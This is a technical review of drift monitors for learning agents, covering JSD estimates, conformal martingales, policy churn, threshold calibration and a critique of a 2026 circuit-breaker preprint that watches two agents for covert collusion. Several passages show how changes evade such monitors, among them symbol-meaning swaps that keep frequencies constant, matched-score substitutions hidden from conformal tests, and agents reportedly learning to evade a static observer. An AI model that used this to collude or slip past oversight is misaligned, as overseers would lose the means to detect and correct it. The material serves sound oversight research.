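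An overseer rarely knows q in advance, so a cruder version adds up JSD estimates after subtracting from each an allowance somewhat above the null level. With four symbols and windows of 100, the estimate averages 0.011 bits before the change and about 0.028 after it. If the allowance is 0.0195, the total falls by about 0.009 bits per window on average before the change and rises by the same amount afterwards. The overseer has to find the cutoff by simulation or from healthy logs. With a moving reference, this version still misses the 40-step drift, because each step adds only 0.0001 bits to the estimate.

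### Conformal martingales

Conformal martingales control false alarms without requiring p or q. They assume that the samples are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from a fixed distribution are exchangeable.

The detector scores each sample, for example by how rare its symbol was in the reference window. It then computes a conformal p-value, which is the newest score's rank among all the scores so far, scaled to between 0 and 1, with ties broken at random. If the samples are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed.

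The detector then bets that the p-values are not uniform. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by a function of each new p-value that averages 1 under the uniform distribution. For example, the multiplier might be 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise. While nothing changes, the expected capital stays at 1, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If a change puts 80% of the p-values below 0.5, the capital grows by an average of 20% per sample and gets from 1 to 20 in about 16 samples.

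The detector is slow to react to a change that follows a long quiet period. A fair bet keeps the average capital at 1 during that period, but the typical capital shrinks, here by about 13% per sample. After 1,000 quiet samples, the detector would need roughly 790 post-change samples to bring its capital up to 20, even if the p-values stayed as skewed as they were just after the change.

In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that, in some examples, the delay of earlier conformal detectors grows in proportion to the time before the change or, for a target average run length γ, with the square root of γ. They instead start a new bet at every time step, so that one always begins close to the change, and combine the bets in a weighted sum. Weights that add up to at most 1 limit the probability of ever raising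 a false alarm. Giving every bet a weight of 1 instead guarantees an average run length of at least γ and limits the probability of a false alarm within the first m samples to m/γ.

An overseer has to choose between the two guarantees, because a detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

They also learn the score from the data, by fitting a histogram to recent ranks and reordering the next ranks so that those that have become more common come last. The delay after a change at time T is then about log T / KL(q‖p) under the first guarantee and log γ / KL(q‖p) under the second. They show that no method with comparable false-alarm control can improve on the leading term for late changes. For the four-symbol example with γ = 10,000, the second formula gives 9.21/0.0523, or 176 samples. This matches the CUSUM figure, although the conformal method doesn't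 need to know either distribution.

This theorem applies to a learning agent only if the samples are independent, there is a single abrupt change, and KL(q‖p) is positive and finite. A finite KL(q‖p) excludes changes that introduce a completely new symbol. The change must also come late enough for the detector to have learned what normal data look like. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that if a distribution-free detector limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, it cannot be certain to catch every possible change that follows a fixed number of normal samples.

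A reinforcement learner violates most of these assumptions because its actions are correlated and its policy changes continually. Using one score per episode instead of one per action would reduce the correlation, but the policy would still drift as the agent learns.

The simulations don't test the full method either. They use a fixed score and normally distributed data whose mean jumps from 0 to 1.2, with 50 streams for each time of change. The restarted method was up to about 350 times faster than the older one when the change came late. In 1,000 streams without a change, it raised a false alarm in 0.1%, well under the permitted 5%. The learned-score version would need a lot of computation if run exactly as written, because the number of updates per sample grows with the square of the number of samples seen, reaching about 50 million at sample 10,000.

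### How much a healthy policy changes

The false alarm rates so far assume that nothing normally changes, but change is normal during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much is normal in agents that estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. In a typical run on Atari video games, a single training update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000.

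They measured change by total variation, but JSD gives the same result for a policy that always takes its preferred action. Each state scores 1 bit if the preferred action changes and 0 if it doesn't. An alarm set at an average policy divergence of 0.1 bits would therefore go off after roughly one ordinary update.

In Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with each update late in training, when performance was flat. An action can switch and then switch back, so these changes don't necessarily move the policy further away. They also may not show up in pooled action counts. An overseer therefore has to measure the normal level of change with the same statistic and time gap that the monitor uses.

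Some churn is useful because rapid policy changes make the agent try different actions. When Schaul and colleagues removed both this source of exploration and the usual random actions, performance often collapsed. They also found that agents produce much more churn than they need for exploration.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the average change in a network's output on a fixed set of inputs left out of the training batch. They found it in several other algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is designed to limit how far each update moves the policy. PPO's limit applies to the states in the batch, so the policy can move further than intended in other states. Larger PPO networks had more churn. Penalising churn usually improved performance, and for the simulated walking robot Ant, with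 networks four times the usual width, it raised the average return from 3,014 to 4,917.

A rise in churn may be a fault worth catching. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn gets worse as agents trained on a series of tasks lose their ability to learn new ones. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also links this loss to increased churn. If the threshold allows for any amount of churn, the detector would miss the problem.

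Normal change also depends on the stage of training. In *Optimizing Predictive Maintenance in Intelligent Manufacturing* (2025), the KL divergence between successive PPO policies was high and erratic at first, then fell below 0.010 after the ninth of 20 iterations and settled at about 0.005 to 0.006. KL is about four times JSD for small changes, so if those values are in nats, the later level corresponds to a JSD of about 0.002 bits. *BinaryPPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two language models, with the KL between successive policies settling within five epochs, or passes through the training data. A constant threshold loose enough for the start of such a run would be far too loose by the end.

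### Calibrating on healthy runs

The most direct solution is to train the same agent several times with different random seeds, record how much its JSD varies when nothing is wrong, and use that variation to set a threshold for each stage. The overseer must decide what counts as a healthy run before looking at the drift scores, because discarding runs that drifted a lot would make the thresholds too low.

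Training can fail even when no fault is suspected. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports on 74 reinforcement learning runs with language models. Eight of the 45 runs that made one update per batch of responses failed, but none of the 25 that also used 1,024 responses per step did. No configuration with several updates per batch trained reliably. The runs also differed in other ways, such as the starting policy and the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, because reliability varied with configuration, healthy runs should have the same configuration as the run they will be used to judge.

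A run can also settle on a poor policy. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a test environment where PPO learned to avoid a room on the best route because its value estimates had generalised badly. If the threshold were calibrated on such runs, the avoidance would count as normal. Checks on reward and on behaviour in important situations should therefore come before any drift calculation.

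With 29 healthy runs, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Fix the codebook, the window length, the reference rule and the checkpoints at which the monitor will compute JSD.
2. Use ten of the runs to calculate the average JSD and its standard deviation at each checkpoint.
3. In each of the other 19 runs, express every JSD as a number of standard deviations above the average for its checkpoint, and record the highest value in the run.
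4. Take the largest of those 19 highest values as the limit, c.
5. In a new run, sound the alarm whenever JSD exceeds the average plus c standard deviations for that checkpoint.

For example, suppose healthy runs have an average JSD of 0.080 bits (standard deviation 0.020) at an early checkpoint and 0.010 bits (standard deviation 0.002) at a late one. If c is 3.1, the thresholds are 0.142 and 0.0162 bits. A reading of 0.05 bits is below average at the early checkpoint but 20 standard deviations above average at the late one.

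If the new run is healthy and has the same configuration, its highest JSD is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 runs. The probability that it ranks first and raises a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20. This bound covers the whole run, so it already accounts for repeated testing, correlation and ordinary learning. It also doesn't require JSD to follow any particular distribution.

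The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, about one set in twenty will give a rate above 14.6%. With only five runs in step 3, the same rule guarantees an average no better than 1 in 6, or about 17%. Needing many runs is an obstacle for large models, where even one extra training run may be too expensive. The overseer could calibrate on smaller models instead, but the rank argument would no longer apply, and Tang and Berseth's results suggest that churn grows with network size.

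A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still miss real changes, so the overseer should also test it by inserting known changes into healthy logs that were not used for calibration. Ackerman and colleagues tested their detector, which monitored an image classifier's confidence, by adding pictures of a digit missing from the classifier's training data. In some tests, the new digit's share jumped immediately to 25%, 50% or 100%. In others, it jumped and later returned to zero, or rose by five percentage points at a time. An overseer can run a similar test on symbols by replacing a growing share of whole episodes with episodes from a deliberately altered agent and recording how long the alarm takes to sound. If a fault could do damage in that time, the monitor needs more samples per window or a higher false alarm rate.

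## Changes that a frequency monitor cannot register

A well-calibrated threshold helps only if the change affects the statistic the overseer monitors. Suppose the sender and receiver in the parcel game always use A for the red box and B for the blue one in the reference window, then always do the reverse in the current window. Parcels are split evenly between the boxes, so each symbol makes up half of all messages in both windows, and the JSD between the symbol frequencies is 0.

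The reference window contains only the symbol-action pairs (A, red) and (B, blue), at 50% each, and the current window contains only (A, blue) and (B, red). The windows share no pairs, so the JSD between their pair frequencies is 1 bit. Nothing else in the log changes. The receiver still opens each box half the time, chooses the right one, and gets perfect reward.

### Splitting the joint divergence

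JSD is the information that one sample gives about its window, Z, when a coin flip picks the window. Here the sample is a pair, made up of a symbol X and an action Y. The information in the pair is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the pair minus the uncertainty afterwards. Subtracting and adding H(Z | X), the uncertainty that remains after seeing only the symbol, splits it in two:

I(Z; X, Y) = H(Z) − H(Z | X, Y)

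= [H(Z) − H(Z | X)] + [H(Z | X) − H(Z | X, Y)]

= I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

This is the chain rule for mutual information. I(Z; X), the frequency part, is the JSD between the two windows' symbol frequencies. I(Z; Y | X), the mapping part, is the information the action adds about the window once the symbol is known. In the example, an A is equally likely to have come from either window, so the frequency part is 0. Seeing the receiver then open blue identifies the window, so the mapping part is 1 bit.

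The mapping part is itself an average of divergences, one per symbol, as Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proves. For each symbol, let w be the probability that an occurrence came from the reference window, and let p and q be the action probabilities after that symbol in the reference and current windows. The symbol's divergence is:

JSD_w(p, q) = H(wp + (1 − w)q) − wH(p) − (1 − w)H(q)

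Each symbol's divergence is weighted by its share of the pooled windows. Applied to states instead of symbols, this weighting gives the 0.107 bits that came from the policy in the earlier two-state example, where visits shifted to 80/20 and the policy changed in state 2. State 2 makes up 35% of the pooled steps, and 71% of those come from the reference window, so w is 0.71 and the weighted JSD for that state is 0.306 bits. Multiplying this by 0.35 gives 0.107 bits. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) derives the same split from the chain rule for KL divergence.

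Oda concludes that the mapping part is exactly 0 if each symbol leads to the same actions with the same probabilities as before, however much the symbol frequencies change. Oda also concludes that if the frequencies stay the same and each symbol always leads to one action, the mapping part in bits equals the share of messages whose action has changed. For example, if a receiver changes its response to symbols that make up 10% of messages, the mapping part is 0.1 bits.

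The third consequence is that a large frequency part forces the mapping part to be small, because the two add up to at most 1 bit. If a sender abandons symbols 1 and 2 for symbols 3 and 4, the frequency part is 1 bit and the mapping part must be 0, whatever the receiver does. This 0 is not evidence that the mapping survived, because the overseer has no symbol for which to compare old and new actions.

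### Estimating the mapping part

The overseer needs a log that pairs each symbol with the action that followed it. Separate tallies of symbols and actions are not enough. With a short list of symbols, the simplest estimate is the plug-in JSD of the pairs minus the plug-in JSD of the symbols. With K symbols, M possible actions after each one and windows of n independent samples, its null level is:

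(KM − 1)/(4n) − (K − 1)/(4n) = K(M − 1)/(4n) nats

For 32 symbols, four actions and windows of 500, this is 0.069 bits, about three times the null level for the symbols alone. It drops to 0 if the receiver always responds to a given symbol in the same way, because an unchanged receiver then adds no variation to that of the symbols. A single different response to a symbol is then evidence that the receiver has changed.

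A permuted baseline for the mapping part must preserve each window's symbol frequencies. The overseer can do this by shuffling the window labels only among occurrences of the same symbol, so that each window keeps its number of As and Bs while their actions mix. This again assumes independent samples; if they are correlated, healthy training runs give a better baseline. To compare more than two windows, the overseer can use a conditional form of the single-window test that Hinder and colleagues proposed. This form checks whether action and arrival time are independent given the symbol.

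Counting fails when X is a representation vector rather than a symbol. Oda instead trains two classifiers to guess which window a sample came from. The first uses X alone, and the second uses both X and Y. Oda then subtracts the second classifier's cross-entropy on held-out data from the first's. The overseer needs equal numbers of samples from the two windows.

Unlike the lower bound from a single classifier, this difference can be too high as well as too low. A poor classifier on X and Y lowers the estimate, and a poor classifier on X alone raises it. Oda constructed a case with no mapping drift in which simple linear classifiers gave 0.024 nats and more flexible ones gave −0.003. An overseer who gets a high estimate should therefore check the classifier that sees only X.

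Oda also tested the method as the number of dimensions increased. Only two dimensions mattered, the mapping had changed for 30% of cases, and each window had 6,000 samples. A nearest-neighbour estimate separated mapping drift perfectly from a shift in the inputs up to 32 dimensions, but did no better than chance at 256. A random forest still separated them perfectly at 128 dimensions, and a gradient-boosting classifier did so at 256. These were classification data with labels for Y, so the figures don't carry over directly to an agent's representations and actions.

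### What a summary leaves out

A frequency monitor reduces each pair to its symbol before comparing windows, so it can respond only to changes in the distribution of symbols. Likewise, any monitor that reduces its data to a summary can respond only to changes in the summary's distribution.

Summarizing a sample cannot increase the JSD between windows, and merging symbols is one case of this. Under the data-processing inequality, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives for mutual information, processing a variable cannot add information about another one. This applies to JSD because JSD is the mutual information between a sample and the window it came from. By the chain rule, the JSD lost is exactly the information that the rest of the sample adds about the window once the summary is known.

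Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, monitored a credit model on 1.37 million loans using only the applicants' features and the model's outputs. When Solozobov flipped up to 25% of the labels that recorded which loans defaulted, none of the monitoring measures changed in any of ten yearly windows. This result was certain in advance because the measures don't take the labels as input, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software.

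A summary can also miss a change in the data it covers. Some monitors count only the points outside the normal range, so a shift in the proportions of normal points leaves the count unchanged. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) reports that on three datasets such a statistic was no better than chance at telling shifted windows from unshifted ones, while detectors that compared whole distributions found the shift.

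### Changes hidden from a conformal test

Conformal tests reduce each sample to a score and then to the rank of that score. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, divides a change into the portion that such a test can detect and the portion that it cannot. Let P be the old distribution and T the new one. Let Q* be a hybrid that has the same distribution of scores as P but matches T among samples with equal scores. Then:

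KL(P‖T) = KL(Q*‖T) + KL(P‖Q*)

The detectable part, KL(Q*‖T), equals the KL divergence between the distributions of the old and new scores. The hidden part, KL(P‖Q*), comes from differences among samples with equal scores.

For example, suppose the frequencies of four symbols change from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and symbols 1 and 4 share a score while symbols 2 and 3 each have their own. The scores show the combined frequency of symbols 1 and 4 rising from 50% to 60%, but not the change in their ratio from 4:1 to 1:1. The hybrid Q*, which combines the old score frequencies with the new ratio, is (0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0.25). Of the total KL divergence of 0.183 bits, 0.044 is detectable and 0.139 is hidden. JSD loses a similar proportion here, with 0.050 bits between the full distributions and 0.011 between the score distributions.

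Hallberg Szabadváry used images to show how a change can stay hidden from a test. He trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence, the highest probability it gave to any digit, as the score. When the stream switched from digits to handwritten letters, a conformal test reacted quickly, and its betting capital grew exponentially. He then built a second stream by replacing each digit with a letter that had almost the same confidence score. The test responded to this stream just as it did to digits.

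The images were matched deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a change is possible but not how often one would arise by chance. The theory also assumes independent samples and a fixed score, so it does not cover a detector that keeps relearning its score, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's does. The hidden part is 0 if the score is the ratio of each sample's new probability to its old one, but an overseer rarely knows the new distribution.

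An earlier note, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, gives an example in which the frequencies change and the mapping does not. The data are pairs of correlated numbers, x and y, and the score is how likely y is given x under the old distribution. When the averages of x and y moved from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the test did not react, because y still depended on x in the same way. A much smaller move to (2, 2) changed that relation and multiplied the betting capital to more than 10²⁵⁵. (Solozobov describes this note the wrong way round, as a case in which the relation changes and the overall distribution stays the same.)

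Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores, since a score that responds to the averages would have detected the larger move. Another change could still leave all the scores unaffected, and testing each score separately requires stricter thresholds to limit false alarms.

### Low divergence, falling precision

A change in mapping can do harm while the monitored divergence stays low. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated such a change in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, using a survey on mental health in technology jobs. They trained a classifier to predict from 22 features whether a respondent had sought treatment. They also fitted a causal model to the survey data and used it to generate new respondents, while gradually weakening the link between treatment and whether mental health problems interfered with work.

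The link between two variables was weakened by up to 50% over 20 steps. The classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The JSD for each variable never exceeded 0.018, against an alarm threshold of 0.1, because each JSD measured one variable alone and the change was in the relationship between them.

Lafrance and colleagues conclude that none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable alarm. But across the 21 settings, including the unweakened one, the highest JSD among all 22 features exceeded 0.1 in 14 cases. They attribute these alerts to sampling noise, because the alerts began while the drift was still slight and did not track its size. An overseer using the same threshold would have received many alerts, none of which identified the weakened link.

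Monitoring precision directly works only if the correct answers arrive in time. With immediate answers, an alarm set to a five-point drop in precision first sounded at step 6. With answers a week late, it first sounded at step 10, and with answers a month late, it did not sound before the simulation ended. An overseer of learning agents has an advantage because the log usually records the action that follows a symbol at once, though it may take a long time to find out whether the action was good.

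### Telling real drift from virtual drift

Mapping drift and frequency drift, known as "real" and "virtual" drift in labelled data, call for different remedies. Retraining makes sense if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, but may waste labels if only the mix of inputs has. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) uses the two parts of the joint divergence to detect drift and identify its type. The detector classifies drift as real if the mapping part is high, and as virtual if only the frequency part is. If the frequency part exceeds 90% of its maximum, the detector marks the windows as not comparable, because the ceiling on the joint divergence then keeps the mapping part low even if the mapping has changed.

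Oda tested the detector on artificial streams of 20,000 samples, with any change coming halfway through. The test included ten runs each of two kinds of real drift, one kind of virtual drift and no drift. The detector raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type of drift correctly, with delays of 500 to 1,650 samples. A detector that used only the inputs missed every real drift. Detectors that tracked prediction errors also raised alarms on virtual drift, which would usually lead to unnecessary retraining. Zero errors in 40 runs are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, and data from real agents are messier than these streams.

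The results were much worse for borderline changes, where the true mapping part was close to the alarm threshold. Repeated tests with ordinary confidence intervals reached a decision in 63% of runs, and the decisions were split almost evenly between the two possible actions. They were little better than coin flips, though each came with apparent statistical support. A sequential test that allowed for repeated looks at the data left these cases undecided, but it took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on clear cases. (Oda puts the extra delay at only 20% elsewhere in the paper.)

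Real drift is not necessarily harmful, since the switch of conventions in the parcel game costs the agents nothing.

### An earlier measure of mapping

Researchers in emergent communication were measuring differences in mapping with JSD by 2020. Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, trained groups of ten agents to coordinate using four signals and four actions. For each pair of agents, they computed a "signaling divergence", the JSD between how often the two agents sent each signal. They also computed a signal-action mapping divergence:

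(1/K) Σ JSD(actions of agent 1 given signal m, actions of agent 2 given signal m)

Agents in a ring, each playing only with its two neighbours, developed local "dialects" with different mappings. The ring also earned the highest rewards of all the networks tested, so the reward did not reveal the disagreement.

Dubova and colleagues compared different agents, and the same agent as speaker and listener, but an overseer could use their measure to compare two windows of one agent's log. Their measure gives every signal equal weight, so a complete change in the response to one of 32 signals scores 0.031 bits even if that signal is rare. The mapping part of the joint JSD weights signals by frequency, so the same change scores only 0.01 bits if the signal makes up 1% of messages. But equal weighting is noisier, because a few occurrences of a rare signal count as much as hundreds of a common one.

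### Changes confined to rare messages

The figure of 0.01 bits follows from a general bound, which is that JSD in bits never exceeds total variation. If 99% of the messages in each window follow the same distribution and only the remaining 1% differ, total variation is at most 0.01, so JSD is at most 0.01 bits, however important those messages are. With 32 symbols and windows of 500, the null level is 0.022 bits, more than twice that maximum. Rare sequences also matter in Liu's 2026 experiment.

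A divergence below the null level can sometimes be detected, because it raises the estimate above what noise alone produces. If a new symbol takes over 1% of messages, the true JSD is between 0.005 and 0.006 bits, which raises the average estimate from about 0.022 to 0.027. The 5% cutoff is 0.032, so the detector would raise an alarm about a fifth of the time. Checking messages against a list of all the symbols seen so far would work far better, because a single occurrence is enough and the new symbol has a 99% chance of occurring at least once in 500 messages.

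The list doesn't help if the symbol is old and only its meaning has changed. The chance of detecting the change then depends on how consistently the receiver normally responds to the symbol. If it always responds the same way, a reversal produces about five exceptions in a window of 500, where an unchanged receiver would produce none. If its responses normally vary, the overseer can learn very little from five occurrences.

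### Partial replies

Each of these limits has a reply that helps but leaves some changes undetected.

| Limit of symbol frequencies | Reply | What the reply still misses |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol leads to a different action | Compare pairs of symbol and action | A change in which state prompts the symbol |
| The encoder and codebook move together | Measure codebook displacement | An encoder that sends inputs to different vectors while the codebook stays still |
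| The change affects only rare symbols | Count rare symbols as one group | One rare symbol replacing another |

Comparing pairs of symbol and action can miss a complete breakdown. Suppose the sender in the parcel game swaps its symbols, but the receiver keeps the old convention. A still leads to red and B to blue, each half the time, so the JSD between the distributions of these pairs before and after the swap is 0. Yet the receiver now opens the wrong box every time. Comparing pairs of state and symbol instead gives a JSD of 1 bit.

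The overseer could compare triples of state, symbol and action to cover both links. But eight states, 32 symbols and four actions give 1,024 possible triples, too many to estimate well from windows of 500. Some relevant variable may also be missing from the log, and a moving reference would still miss gradual drift.

Grouping rare symbols makes a shared change easier to detect because it lowers the null level. If the rare symbols rise together from 1% to 4% of messages, counting them as one group against all other symbols gives a JSD of 0.007 bits. This is well above the 5% cutoff, which is 0.0028 bits for two outcomes and windows of 500. The overseer has to choose the group from the reference window or earlier data, because choosing it after seeing the current window would produce false alarms.

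Reward is also easy to monitor, and it would fall to zero at once in the breakdown above. But agents that keep learning may recover before a monitor has gathered enough evidence. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes this problem in classifiers that adapt as new data arrive. Updates to the classifier's decision trees absorbed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors after a change, which left little for an external monitor to detect. The parcel agents could likewise be back at full reward under a new convention by the time the overseer looks, with each symbol still making up half of all messages.

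## The circuit-breaker experiment with two communicating agents

In a 2026 preprint, Liu includes JSD monitoring in a system called the Dynamic Representational Circuit Breaker. The system tracks the symbols that two learning agents exchange and disrupts their training when it detects signs of a private code. The abstract lists JSD among the signals used to decide when to intervene, but the formula for that decision doesn't include it, and the preprint doesn't report JSD values for any run.

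Liu, the sole author, submitted the preprint in March 2026 and labels it a preliminary version. There seems to be no later version, public code or independent replication, so readers can check the claims only by comparing the preprint's numbers with each other.

### The game and the three conditions

As in Liu's 2025 preprint, the agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round includes a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection. The stated payoff for cooperation depends on whether the digit is odd or even.

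| Outcome | Odd digit | Even digit |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 5 each |
| One defects | 5 for the defector, −1 for the other | 5 for the defector, −1 for the other |
| Both defect | 0 each | 0 each |

Both agents train on their joint reward, which is 6 or 10 if they cooperate and at most 4 otherwise, so cooperating is the best choice whatever the digit.

The agents communicate through a codebook of 32 vectors, each with 64 dimensions. Liu trained them for 1,500 rounds with each of five random seeds, under three conditions: no monitoring, a static monitor with a single observer and fixed thresholds, and the full circuit breaker, which has several observers and thresholds that adjust during training.

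### Three signals and a score

The first signal is JSD, computed from smoothed symbol counts in a sliding window. Liu doesn't give the window length, so readers can't work out how much JSD would vary by chance.

The second signal is codebook displacement over one window. Liu treats high displacement with low JSD as a sign that the agents are changing their code while keeping their symbol frequencies constant. The preprint gives no displacement readings or threshold either.

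The third signal is observer accuracy. An observer is a small neural network that predicts Agent B's action from Agent A's symbols. The circuit breaker has eight observers, each starting from different random weights. Every round it picks three at random, averages their accuracy and trains them on that round's message and action. Every 100 rounds it replaces one of the eight with an untrained network. Liu reasons that agents could learn to fool a single observer but would find it harder to fool a changing group.

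A drop in observer accuracy could in principle reveal a swap of meanings that JSD misses, because the observers would predict wrongly until they learned the new meanings. This only works if Agent B's actions vary. If B always cooperates, an observer can predict its actions without looking at the symbols B's partner sends.

The system combines joint reward R and observer accuracy A into a collusion score S:

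S = α × R/(A + 0.1) + (1 − α) × S_previous

The constant α, whose value Liu doesn't give, sets how quickly the score responds to new rounds. If the joint reward is 9 and the observers are always right, the score settles at 9/1.1, or about 8.2. If their accuracy drops to 0.4, the score rises to 18. High reward combined with low accuracy therefore counts as evidence of collusion.

When the score passes certain thresholds, the system subtracts a penalty from the agents' learning signal, cuts their rewards to 0.1 for 15 rounds, or resets the codebook and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the networks' weights).

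The preprint is inconsistent about whether JSD can trigger the circuit breaker. In one passage, the breaker activates when the "cumulative JSD shift" passes the reset threshold, but in another Liu compares the same threshold with the collusion score. The threshold is 18 in the main setting. A single JSD reading can't exceed 1 bit, so at least 18 readings would have to be added together to reach the threshold. Liu gives no formula for adding them, and the formula for the collusion score fits the threshold much better.

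### The JSD threshold and the four phases

Liu sets the JSD threshold at half the average JSD of the first 50 rounds. When JSD drops below it, the system classifies the agents' communication as having stabilized and is supposed to examine their collusion score more closely. Most drift monitors react to high readings, but this one also uses low readings.

The same threshold helps to sort the agents' behaviour into four phases.

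| Phase | Reward | Observer accuracy | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Variance above 80% of its initial level | Not used | Not used |
| Covert collusion | High and stable | Below 0.85 | Not used |
| Boundary oscillation | Not used | At least 0.85 | Above the threshold |
| Transparent convergence | Stable | Close to 1 | Below the threshold |

JSD separates only the last two phases, and the observers predict well in both. It isn't used to identify covert collusion, the phase the system exists to prevent.

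Elsewhere, Liu says that low accuracy can mean that a task is easy, and that a low JSD identifies such cases as transparent convergence. This contradicts the table, where accuracy below 0.85 with a high, stable reward counts as covert collusion regardless of the JSD. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the experiment is an easy task, so the same run could count as either covert collusion, the most dangerous phase, or transparent convergence, the safest.

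### Reported results

The reward figures below cover the last 300 rounds, and the accuracy figures cover the last 1,000.

| Measure | No monitoring | Static monitor | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean joint reward, five seeds | 9.007 | 9.037 | 8.996 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.087 |
| Mean observer accuracy, one seed | Not reported | 0.858 | 0.938 |
| Lowest observer accuracy, one seed | Not reported | 0.003 | 0.035 |
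| Standard deviation of accuracy, one seed | Not reported | 0.214 | 0.122 |
| Accuracy below 0.5, one seed | Not reported | 75 occasions | 14 occasions |
| Accuracy below 0.1, five seeds | Not reported | 45 occasions | 31 occasions |
| JSD | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The circuit breaker also made training take 15 to 22% longer.

Liu argues that the static monitor failed because it didn't significantly change the reward (p = 0.35), which Liu takes to show that the agents learned to evade it. The circuit breaker didn't significantly change the reward either (p = 0.85), but Liu counts this as a success because the breaker is meant to make communication transparent without hurting performance. Only observer accuracy therefore distinguishes the success from the failure.

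It is also unclear whether the static monitor changed anything, because there are no accuracy figures for unmonitored agents. Liu could have had an observer record predictions in the unmonitored runs without affecting the agents. If the observer's accuracy had varied as much there, the low readings under the static monitor would be a normal part of learning.

Nothing in the game rewards the agents for being hard to predict, and the static monitor penalizes them for it, because lower prediction accuracy raises the collusion score. The agents therefore have a reason to become easier to predict and no obvious reason to develop a code that the observer can't read.

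### What the rewards suggest

The reported rewards are higher than the stated payoffs allow. All three conditions average about 9 points per round, but if odd and even digits are equally common, the highest possible average is (6 + 10)/2 = 8, which a pair earns by always cooperating.

In Liu's 2025 preprint, mutual cooperation earns 8 or 10 points, an average of 9. Liu may have reused these payoffs without updating the description.

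The spread of the rewards also fits this explanation. If every round gives a reward of 8 or 10 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 1 point per round, and an average over 300 rounds has a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. The unmonitored runs have a standard deviation of 0.054 between seeds, so chance variation in the digits is enough to explain their differences. The comparison between 9.007 and 9.037 therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of monitoring.

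The agents must also have cooperated almost all the time. A round in which one agent defects yields at least 4 points less than a round of cooperation, so the average would be noticeably below 9 if an agent defected in more than about 1% of rounds.

Liu reports a standard deviation of 1.000 for the rewards within circuit-breaker runs, which is what a pair that always cooperated would produce. Liu attributes it to the periods when the system cut rewards, but a single 15-round cut in the last 300 rounds would raise the standard deviation to about 2.2 and lower that run's average to about 8.6. Either the system made almost no cuts in those rounds, or the published rewards leave them out.

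If the agents were nearly always cooperating in all three conditions, there was hardly any variation in behaviour for their symbols to coordinate.

### One observer compared with three

The improvement in observer accuracy is harder to dismiss, but the two conditions measure accuracy differently. The static monitor uses one observer's accuracy, while the circuit breaker uses the average of three. Averaging reduces extreme readings even if the agents behave the same.

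If three observers made independent errors and each one's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.214, as the static monitor's does, their average accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.214/√3, or 0.124. The circuit breaker's reported standard deviation is 0.122. The close match may be partly a coincidence, because observers that see the same message and action tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of averaging.

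Averaging can also raise the lowest reading. If two observers have an accuracy of 0.003 and the third is an untrained network at 0.5, the average is 0.169. The average falls below 0.1 only if all three do badly at once. Liu calls a reading below 0.1 a "Deep Deception Event" and presents the drop in these events from 45 to 31 as a result of the circuit breaker, but averaging alone would tend to produce a drop.

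The counts aren't strong evidence. Each condition has 5,000 rounds across the five seeds, so the fall from 45 events to 31 is a fall in rate from 0.9% to 0.6%. If all the events were independent and equally likely in both conditions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. The events probably come in clusters, which would weaken the evidence further.

A very low reading also doesn't necessarily indicate deception. An observer trained on one message per round is either right or wrong, so its accuracy would be 0 or 1. A reading of 0.003 looks more like the probability the observer assigned to the action Agent B took. If so, it could mean that Agent B had cooperated for a long time and then defected once, perhaps as part of ordinary exploration.

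This explanation is consistent with the rewards. If one agent defected in each of the static monitor's 45 events, the average reward over the 5,000 rounds would drop by only about 0.045, too little to stand out. Under this explanation, a "deception event" would be a round in which coordination failed. To test this, Liu would need to publish the actions and rewards from those rounds.

The mean accuracy figures come from one seed, which Liu describes as representative. That seed accounts for 75 of the 166 times the static monitor's accuracy fell below 0.5 across all five seeds, while the other four averaged about 23 each. The static monitor therefore performed unusually badly in the chosen seed, and the improvement from 0.858 to 0.938 may be much larger than in a typical run. A fair comparison would use all five seeds and record both one observer's accuracy and the pool's average in every condition.

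### When cooperation triggers the breaker

A fully predictable pair that always cooperates has an average collusion score of 8.2. Liu tested three combinations of thresholds, and whether the system worked depended on whether the thresholds were above 8.2.

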